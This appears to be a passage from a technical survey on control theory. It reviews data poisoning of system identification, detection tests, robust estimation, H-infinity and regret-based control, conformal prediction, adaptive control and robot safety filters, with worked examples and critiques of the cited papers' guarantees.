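Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, examined which statistical tests reveal tampering. Three of them are useful against simple cases:

- The residuals of the least-squares fit may be too large. An engineer who knows the noise variance can test this.
- Successive residuals may be correlated. Each recorded state is the successor in one transition and the start in the next, so changing it affects two residuals in a row.
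- The recorded inputs may fail to explain the motion. For the system x⁺ = 0.7x + 0.5u + w with 1,000 samples, a standard F-statistic was 233 with genuine input records and 0.15 when the recorded inputs had nothing to do with the real ones.

Tampering designed with these tests in mind can pass them. In a simulation with four state variables and 500 samples, Russo limited the changes to 5 percent of the size of the data. The estimate of A was wrong by about 2 on average, and the tests showed nothing unusual. This error is as large as the shift in Digge and colleagues' theorem, but has a different form and does not necessarily destabilise every controller. Russo suggests watermarking or encrypting the data instead of relying on tests.

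Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no test can certify from the stored data alone that the data are clean. In the scalar case, untouched transitions from a system with coefficient a can be identical to altered transitions from a system with coefficient a − δ, so any test must give the same answer for both. Given knowledge about the noise or the inputs, the tests above can rule out some kinds of tampering, but data that pass them may still have been altered in other ways.

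Shinohara and colleagues assume that the inputs and some of the output records are in protected storage, while an attacker can change the other output records in any way. The unprotected records then cannot improve any worst-case guarantee, so a design that ignores them is as good as any. Even knowing how many records the attacker can change does not make the tampering detectable. Engineers who know what each sensor measures can find a false reading by comparing it with the others, but if they have to learn this from the same data, a false record may look like one from a genuine sensor that measures something else. For the same reason, engineers cannot use the data to guarantee that an unprotected output stays within a safety limit, so Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting every output that has one.

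### Repairing the records

Clean measurements taken during operation can make up for the missing information. Shinohara and colleagues use them in a defence called Secure DeePC. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which predicts a system's future behaviour by combining stretches of recorded data instead of fitting a model.

At first, the controller uses only the protected records and adds a small random signal to the input. Once the inputs have varied enough, it learns from the new measurements how each unprotected output depends on recent inputs and protected outputs. It applies this relation to the old experiment to recover the values the unprotected sensors must have recorded. Any difference from the stored values reveals the tampering. From then on, the controller uses the repaired data and all the outputs.

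In simulations of a linearised pendulum on a cart, the attacker altered the record of the cart's speed. Ordinary DeePC diverged in all 20 runs. A controller that used only the protected records followed its reference but exceeded the speed limit. Secure DeePC exceeded the limit slightly at the start and then stayed within it. The theory guarantees that, in this set-up, Secure DeePC switches to repaired data within about four seconds.

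The repair is exact only for a linear system without noise, and the protected outputs must be enough to determine the state. The random signal in the simulation was at most 0.0001, while inputs could reach 5. On a real machine, ordinary sensor noise would probably mask such a small signal, so the engineer would need a stronger one. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy data and attacks on the new measurements to future work.

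### Recovering a system from partly corrupted samples

If an attacker can corrupt only a minority of the samples, a robust estimator may not need protected storage. Suppose the scalar system has no input and no noise. Minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors gives

Σ |x⁺ − âx| = Σ |x| · |x⁺/x − â|

The best â is a weighted median of the ratios x⁺/x, with weights |x|. Every untouched record has the ratio a. If these records carry more than half the total weight, the estimate is exactly a, however extreme the others are. For example, with ten records at x = 1, a = 1.2, and one successor changed from 1.2 to 21.2, the median of the ratios is still 1.2. Least squares gives 3.2, and a controller based on the least-squares estimate would double deviations at each step.

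*Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data* (2016) proves a similar result for certain polynomial systems. If the corruption affects few enough samples, minimising absolute errors recovers both the coefficients and the corruption with high probability.

Other work considers attacks on the motion itself, in the form of occasional large disturbances. Each of these can affect several later measurements. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) guarantees exact recovery if the probability of an attack at each step is below

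1/(4k − 2)

where k sets how many steps of the system's response the method estimates. The theorem assumes that the effect of an attack disappears completely after 2k − 1 steps, so the condition keeps the expected share of affected records below one half. For k = 5, the limit is 5.6 percent. The attacker may choose the disturbances freely, and they need not average to zero. *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that minimising the sum of unsquared error lengths recovers the system sooner and more accurately than summing the absolute errors of the separate components.

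Exact recovery requires the untouched records to agree perfectly. With ordinary noise in every record, their ratios scatter around a, and an attacker can pull the median to one side. If all records start at x = 1, the noise is normally distributed and the attacker pushes 10 percent of the successors far upwards, the median settles 0.14 standard deviations of the noise above a. More data do not remove this bias. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) proves a general version for symmetrically distributed noise. For any attack probability above zero, an attacker can keep a broad class of convex estimators from converging to the true system. The class includes least squares, absolute errors and the Huber estimator, which treats small errors as least squares does and large ones as absolute errors does. The remaining error can still be small enough for control, as in the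 example.

Kanakeri and Mitra obtain a bound on the remaining error for the median of least-squares fits that they use against heavy-tailed noise. An attacker may replace a fraction η of the independent runs with anything. The error bound then gains a term proportional to

d^{3/2} · √η

where d is the number of state variables. This term does not shrink with more data. With 1,000 runs and η = 1 percent, 10 corrupted runs can spoil at most 10 of 40 groups, each containing 25 runs. With 100,000 runs there are 1,000 corrupted ones, and keeping the same share of groups clean takes 4,000 groups, again of 25 runs. The individual estimates are therefore no more accurate than before. The theorem also limits η itself, and the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/d².

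Even when full recovery is impossible, some quantities may still be recoverable. In an example in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025), five measurements give the values s, t, s + t, s and t, where s and t are averages of five unknown numbers. If an attacker changes one measurement, the others still determine s and t, though not the five numbers. A controller that needs only s and t would be unaffected.

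### Worst-case control of chosen disturbances

Now let the model be correct, but let an opponent choose the disturbances while the system runs. H-infinity control, which Zames introduced in 1981, assumes no probability distribution for them. It bounds the ratio of the total cost to the total squared disturbance, whatever pattern the disturbances follow:

Σ (x² + u²) ≤ γ² Σ w²

for a system that starts at rest. The design seeks the controller with the smallest γ. One can think of it as a game in which the engineer chooses the controller to minimise the ratio and the opponent chooses the disturbances to maximise it.

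For x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, the linear quadratic regulator is u = −0.79x. It achieves the lowest possible average cost, 1.95 per step, when the disturbances are independent with variance 1. But a constant disturbance of size 1 keeps the state away from the target and raises the cost to 4.63 per step. The H-infinity controller is u = −1.2x, which leaves x⁺ = w. Its cost is 2.44 times the total squared disturbance whatever the pattern of disturbances, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing the pattern carefully. Compared with the regulator, the H-infinity controller has a 25 percent higher average cost but nearly halves the worst-case cost.

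The ratio γ² holds for disturbances of any size, but it does not by itself limit the cost or the state. In the loop x⁺ = w, a disturbance of 1,000 moves the state to 1,000. No controller can prevent this, because the disturbance acts after the controller has chosen its input. A proof that the state stays below 2 therefore has to assume that every disturbance is below 2. A proof with random noise relies instead on a distribution that makes large values unlikely.

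H-infinity design does not protect against altered data. It produces a linear feedback that stabilises the system as it appears in that data, and under the assumptions of Digge and colleagues, every such feedback fails.

### Regret without a noise distribution

A worst-case design is unnecessarily cautious if the actual disturbances follow a harmless or predictable pattern. Nonstochastic online control is designed to learn the pattern during operation. It allows any sequence of disturbances, each no larger than a fixed size W, and the cost function may change from step to step.

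If a is known, the controller can calculate each past disturbance from the observed motion. In the scalar system it can then apply

u_t = −ax_t + M·w_{t−1}

which gives x_{t+1} = w_t + M·w_{t−1}. For a constant wind, M = −1 keeps the state at zero after the first step. For a disturbance that changes sign at every step, M = 1 does so. The wrong choice doubles the deviation in either case. The controller starts with some value of M and adjusts it after each step in the direction that would have lowered the recent cost.

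Regret here is the controller's total cost minus that of the best fixed controller in a chosen class, such as all stabilising linear feedbacks, chosen in hindsight for the same sequence of disturbances. In the earlier sections, regret compared the cost with the best long-run average under random noise. Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a known linear system with convex costs, regret over T steps grows at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors. For an unknown system, Hazan, Kakade and Singh obtained a bound of order T^⅔ in 2020.

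A controller with low regret can still perform badly if every controller in the comparison class does. Regret also compares controllers under the same disturbances, although an opponent who reacts to the controller in use might have chosen different disturbances against another.

The regret bound also requires the limit W. Suppose a first shock of size D is followed by a second shock of either D or −D. In hindsight, M = −1 or M = 1, respectively, would have cancelled the second shock. But the controller must fix M before the sign is revealed, so for one of the two signs its loss from the second shock, and therefore its regret at that step, is at least D². Without a limit on D, no bound on regret can hold.

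If a disturbance exceeds the assumed W, the regret guarantee no longer holds, but the loop can remain stable. In this example, as long as the controller keeps M between −1 and 1, the state never exceeds the combined size of the last two disturbances. One oversized disturbance therefore disappears from the state after two steps, although it may leave M at a poor value for longer.

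## Can a violated assumption be detected or corrected while the system runs?

At each step, the controller predicts the system's next state, and the sensors then measure it. The difference between the two is the residual, or prediction error. Software can compare each residual with the limit assumed in a proof and raise an alarm when the residual exceeds it.

### What a residual can refute

Suppose a proof for the scalar example assumes |a − â| ≤ 0.2 and |w| ≤ 0.1. Under the controller u = −âx the model predicts a next state of zero, so the residual is simply the next state:

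r = (a − â)x + w

If both assumptions hold, the residual r satisfies |r| ≤ 0.2|x| + 0.1. A single larger residual proves that at least one assumption is false, but doesn't show which. With noisy sensors, the limit must also include the largest possible measurement error.

Small residuals prove much less, because feedback can keep the state where a model error has little effect. If the true error |a − â| is 0.5 and the disturbances stay within 0.04, the state settles within 0.08 of the target. The residuals then never exceed 0.08, and the alarm, which has a limit of 0.3, doesn't sound. If something later pushes the state to 1, the next residual is at least 0.46 and the alarm sounds.

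If the residuals were independent draws from one distribution, 300 steps without an alarm would show with 95 percent confidence that violations occur in at most 1 percent of steps. But this holds only for the states the system has been visiting. Two systems can agree in all of those states and differ in the next one, so any statement about the next step needs an assumption that links it to the past. In the earlier example of a model that is wrong only between 1.9 and 2.1, a run from 1.8 produces no residual, and a run from 4 raises its first alarm only after the state is trapped.

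### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses exchangeability as this link. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, as with independent draws from one distribution. Take the sizes of t past residuals, sort them, and let Γ be the qth smallest, where

q = (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The next residual is then at most Γ with probability at least 1 − δ, because it is equally likely to take any of the t + 1 ranks. For δ = 0.02 and 100 residuals, Γ is the 99th smallest. With fewer than 49 residuals, Γ has no finite value.

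This argument does not depend on assumptions about the model or the tails of the noise. A bad model or heavy tails only make Γ larger. But the probability is an average over states, so the limit can fail every time in a region the system rarely visits.

A control loop also violates exchangeability, because each state depends on the one before and changing the controller changes which states the system visits. If a model omits the term 0.1x³ and there is no noise, residuals never exceed 0.1 within 1 of a target at x = 0, but the residual at x = 2 is 0.8. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) lists extensions for particular kinds of change, such as covariate shift, where only the distribution of the predictor's inputs changes.

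### Adjusting the limit after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability and adjust the limit during operation. Let α be the target miss rate, and let err_t be 1 if the outcome at step t falls outside the predicted set and 0 otherwise. The method builds each set for a miss rate of α_t, which it updates by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

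A miss lowers α_t and widens the next set, while a hit raises α_t slightly and narrows it. Below zero, the set contains every possible outcome, so a miss is impossible and α_t rises again. Above one, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

(average of err_t) − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT)

and the right side is at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT). With α = α₁ = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, there are at most 23 misses in the first 1,000 steps, whatever the data.

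The long-run guarantee on the miss rate holds even for a worthless predictor. Suppose every finite prediction set misses. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0098 and each hit raises it by 0.0002, so once α_t is near zero, each miss is followed by about 49 steps with a set that contains every possible state. The miss rate is exactly 2 percent, but 98 percent of the time the set gives the controller no information about the next state. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses the guarantee's generality to recompute past residuals and react faster to a change. The guarantee still holds because it depends only on the update of α_t.

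The rule also doesn't control the error at a given step. If the residuals keep shrinking for 1,000 steps, there may be no misses, in which case α_t climbs to 0.22. If conditions then change, 23 misses can follow in a row. The long-run miss rate is still close to 2 percent, but a robot could hit an obstacle during any of those 23 steps.

A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds how far α_t is from its ideal value over short periods. Bounding the miss rate over such a period also requires assuming that the probability of a miss changes smoothly with α_t. The 2021 version of the result needed more assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known and that the prediction model is never refitted.

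### A shield for robots with hidden parameters

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety mechanism on the adaptive rule. Two types of simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without violating a safety constraint. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction changed between episodes, and the robots could not observe these parameters. In training, the parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The tests with unfamiliar dynamics used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and added more obstacles.

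The dynamics model is a weighted sum of pre-trained neural networks, and least squares fits the weights to recent transitions. When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and subtracts a multiple of Γ_t from the predicted safety margin. It then picks one of the best actions whose margin is still positive. If no action has a positive margin, it takes the least bad one. The target miss rate was 2 percent.

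The shield was active in 7 to 29 percent of steps. Together with a training penalty for risky actions, it lengthened run time by 5 to 45 percent. Their combined effect on safety varied. With PPO-Lagrangian as the base algorithm, the robot violated the constraint in 13.4 percent of steps on one circle task. Adding the shield and penalty lowered this to between 2.0 and 4.3 percent, depending on the number of sampled actions, even though only the unshielded version knew the true parameters. On one goal task, the rate was 3.4 percent without the shield and penalty and between 3.4 and 3.8 percent with them. With RCPO as the base algorithm, adding both lowered the rate in 19 of 32 combinations of task and number of sampled actions. For unfamiliar parameters, Kwon and colleagues report a consistently good balance between reward and violations.

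Their safety proof assumes that at every step the prediction error is at most Γ_t with probability at least 1 − δ. The average rate of violations is then at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check. The adaptive rule doesn't guarantee this assumption, because it controls a frequency over time and not a probability at each step. For an average, however, the frequency is enough. When an action passes the check, a violation requires a prediction error above Γ_t, so violations cannot outnumber misses plus steps without a passing action. This gives a long-run bound of δ + ε̄ without the calibration assumption, provided that the shield checks every risky step.

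The uncertainty then moves into ε̄. With the worthless predictor above, no action passes in 98 percent of steps, and the bound is 100 percent. The long run is also hard to reach in practice, because calibration restarts in each episode and the first 100 steps have no conformal limit. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the modelling assumptions don't hold.

### Cancelling the error instead of bounding it

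Adaptive control uses the residual to change the input. L1 adaptive control, which engineers have flown on a Learjet and on a scaled-down NASA transport aircraft, has three components: a predictor, an adaptation law and a low-pass filter. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, extend it to systems with random noise. In their setting the state changes at the rate

f(x) + gu + Λ(x)

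plus noise whose strength is partly unknown and may depend on the state. The engineer knows f and g but not the error Λ. (All of these may also vary with time.)

The predictor simulates the known dynamics together with the current estimate of Λ. After every sampling period T_s, the adaptation law compares the predicted state x̂ with the real state x and sets the new estimate to about (x − x̂)/T_s. For example, if an unmodelled push accelerates a vehicle by 0.5 m/s² for 0.01 seconds, its speed is 0.005 m/s above the prediction, and dividing by 0.01 seconds gives 0.5 m/s². The method estimates only the present value of Λ, not how Λ depends on the state, so it needs no training data.

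Noise makes these estimates erratic. Over one sampling period T_s, it moves the state by an amount proportional to √T_s, so its contribution to the estimate scales as 1/√T_s. Sampling 100 times as often makes that contribution ten times larger. The low-pass filter therefore passes only the slower part of the estimate to the controller, which subtracts it through the input.

The theory compares the real system with a nominal one that has no Λ and only the known noise. It guarantees that the Wasserstein distance between their state distributions always stays below a radius ρ that the engineer can compute in advance. Distributionally robust control, by contrast, usually needs samples or an assumed set of distributions.

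Such a radius gives a bound on collision risk. If the root-mean-square version of the distance is below 0.1 metres, then at any given moment the probability that the real state is inside an obstacle is at most 1 percentage point higher than the probability that the nominal state is within 1 metre of it. This doesn't limit the probability of a collision at some point during a long run, because the ball contains distributions of states, not of whole trajectories.

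The theorem puts these limits on the uncertainty:

- Λ grows at most in proportion to the state and changes at a limited rate, with known constants.
- The unknown part of the noise grows at most like the square root of the size of the state. The noise itself comes from Brownian motion, which excludes sudden jumps.
- Without noise, any two trajectories of the nominal system approach each other exponentially at a known rate.
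- The part of Λ that acts in directions the input cannot reach is small compared with that rate.

The controller must also measure the whole state. These conditions allow disturbances with no fixed upper limit, which a tube or set-membership method would not. But the engineer must know the constants before the system runs. The cubic term 0.1x³ also exceeds any linear growth limit once the state is large enough.

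### Changing the model after an abrupt shift

If the dynamics change permanently, it is natural to change the model too. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, do this with a latent model, which infers a compact internal state from the observations. Their residual monitor is the surprise

S_t = −log p(o_{t+1})

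where p(o_{t+1}) is the probability density that the model assigned to the observation that followed. High surprise tightens the safety constraints in a predictive controller and triggers an update of the model's parameters. A limit on the size of each update keeps the internal representation from changing too fast.

In the main simulation, a system with two state variables had to follow a wave of height 1 while both variables stayed within ±3. After its dynamics changed abruptly at step 300, predictive control with the old model had a persistent tracking error. Robust predictive control respected the constraints but stayed conservative. The adaptive controller returned to accurate tracking after a short disturbance and never violated a constraint. It also coped with a drifting sensor and with gradually changing dynamics. Removing either the limit on updates or the constraint tightening led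 to worse tracking or violations. Nuchkrua and Boonto show these comparisons in graphs and give no error figures.

The test was fairly gentle. The system was stable before and after the change. Ignoring a small nonlinear term, the new dynamics shrink deviations by about 7 percent per step, up from about 3 percent. The wave used only a third of the permitted range. The parameters that changed were the matrices of a nearly linear model, so the simulation provides little evidence about large neural networks.

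The safety proof also has gaps. For a constraint that changes as fast as the state, it requires a margin of at least one standard deviation of the prediction. In one dimension with normally distributed errors, the state exceeds a one-standard-deviation margin 16 percent of the time, and limiting violations to 1 percent would require 2.3 standard deviations. The proof also assumes that surprise is never negative, but it is negative whenever the probability density exceeds 1. With the noise levels in the simulation, a correct model that predicts perfectly from a known state has a surprise of about −5.8. Taken literally, the margin formula then loosens the constraint. The stability theorem assumes that the estimation error stays bounded during adaptation, which is what most needs proving after an abrupt change.

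### Safety filters and backup controllers

A safety filter overrides the main controller only when necessary. Wang and colleagues divide it into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that replaces the actions that fail. The system stays safe indefinitely if it starts where the fallback can keep it safe, the fallback's actions always pass the monitor's check, and the filter replaces every action that fails. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set, which restricts the main controller least but can make the motion erratic. Others choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

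All of this depends on the model used to judge safety. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², which would stop it in half a metre. The filter can let it continue at full speed until the wall is half a metre away. If a wet floor reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s, although every component worked as designed.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) applies a backup controller to a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. A learned policy proposes forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second. The backup manoeuvre lets the commanded speeds decay to zero. A filter simulates this stop over four seconds and checks the obstacle points from 120 laser rays at 20 future times, giving 2,400 conditions. It combines these with conditions on the present state, the final state and the inputs into a single inequality, so a simple formula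 gives the smallest correction to the proposed command.

Their theorem guarantees that the robot stays clear of the measured obstacles if the merged condition holds at the start and the filter can enforce it continuously. But the theorem applies to a reduced model of the robot, with a position on the floor, a heading and three speeds. A separate controller moves the legs, and Cinun and Hu state that the proof does not cover errors in how the body follows the commands. The proof also does not cover hidden obstacles, unmodeled moving obstacles, arbitrary sensor noise, or what happens between the checked times or between filter updates.

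With the printed parameters, the robot in the reduced model stops from 2 m/s within 0.25 metres, which takes an average deceleration of 8 m/s². A robot that brakes half as hard needs 0.5 metres. The design leaves some room for this by requiring an extra 0.6 metres of clearance at the end of the stop. However, this requirement makes the final condition fail in gaps narrower than about two metres, and the theorem no longer applies there. The laser rays are 3 degrees apart, so at a distance of 5 metres a pole up to 26 centimetres wide can fit between two of them.

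With the filter on, the simulated robot reached its goal in 99.7 percent of runs on the training maps. On three unfamiliar maps, it succeeded in 98.8, 88.6 and 61.4 percent of runs, and the rest ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The real robot ran 30 trials on each of two layouts and succeeded in 73.3 percent on one and 76.7 percent on the other. The best competing methods reached 63.3 and 16.7 percent, respectively.

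Another of their experiments suggests that the theorem explains only part of this success. They trained a second policy with the same filter but ignored the filter's correction when computing the policy's updates. On the hardest map, this policy succeeded in 6.2 percent of runs, compared with 61.4 percent for the first. Because both policies ran with the same filter, and therefore had the same formal guarantee, much of the difference must have come from what the first policy had learned, such as keeping away from places where the filter cannot help.

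### Weaker assumptions and late corrections

These methods require different assumptions. A safety filter requires assumptions only about the fallback and the reduced model, which are usually much easier to check than the learned policy. The adaptive conformal rule requires no assumption about the data, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only a long-run frequency. L1-DRAC assumes a limit on the disturbance's growth instead of a fixed limit on the disturbance, which is weaker in one respect, but it adds conditions on smoothness and on the nominal system. Assuming that error stays bounded during adaptation is hardly weaker than assuming a correct model, because nobody can check that assumption before the change happens.

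No online correction can act on an unforeseen error before it has occurred once. In the example with the band between 1.9 and 2.1, let the controller u = −0.5x also subtract the last residual from its input. From x = 2, the state first stays at 2, which produces a residual of 1. The corrected input then moves the state to 1, outside the band. The correction is now out of date and makes the state overshoot to −0.5, but the state then halves at each step toward the target. The correction works even though the model error starts abruptly at the edges of the band, which violates the smoothness condition of L1 control. If the state had to be below 1.5 after the first step, the same correction would have come too late. A controller can still achieve stability and a low average cost after a few bad steps, but guaranteeing that the system never crosses a limit requires an error bound that already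 holds at the first bad step.
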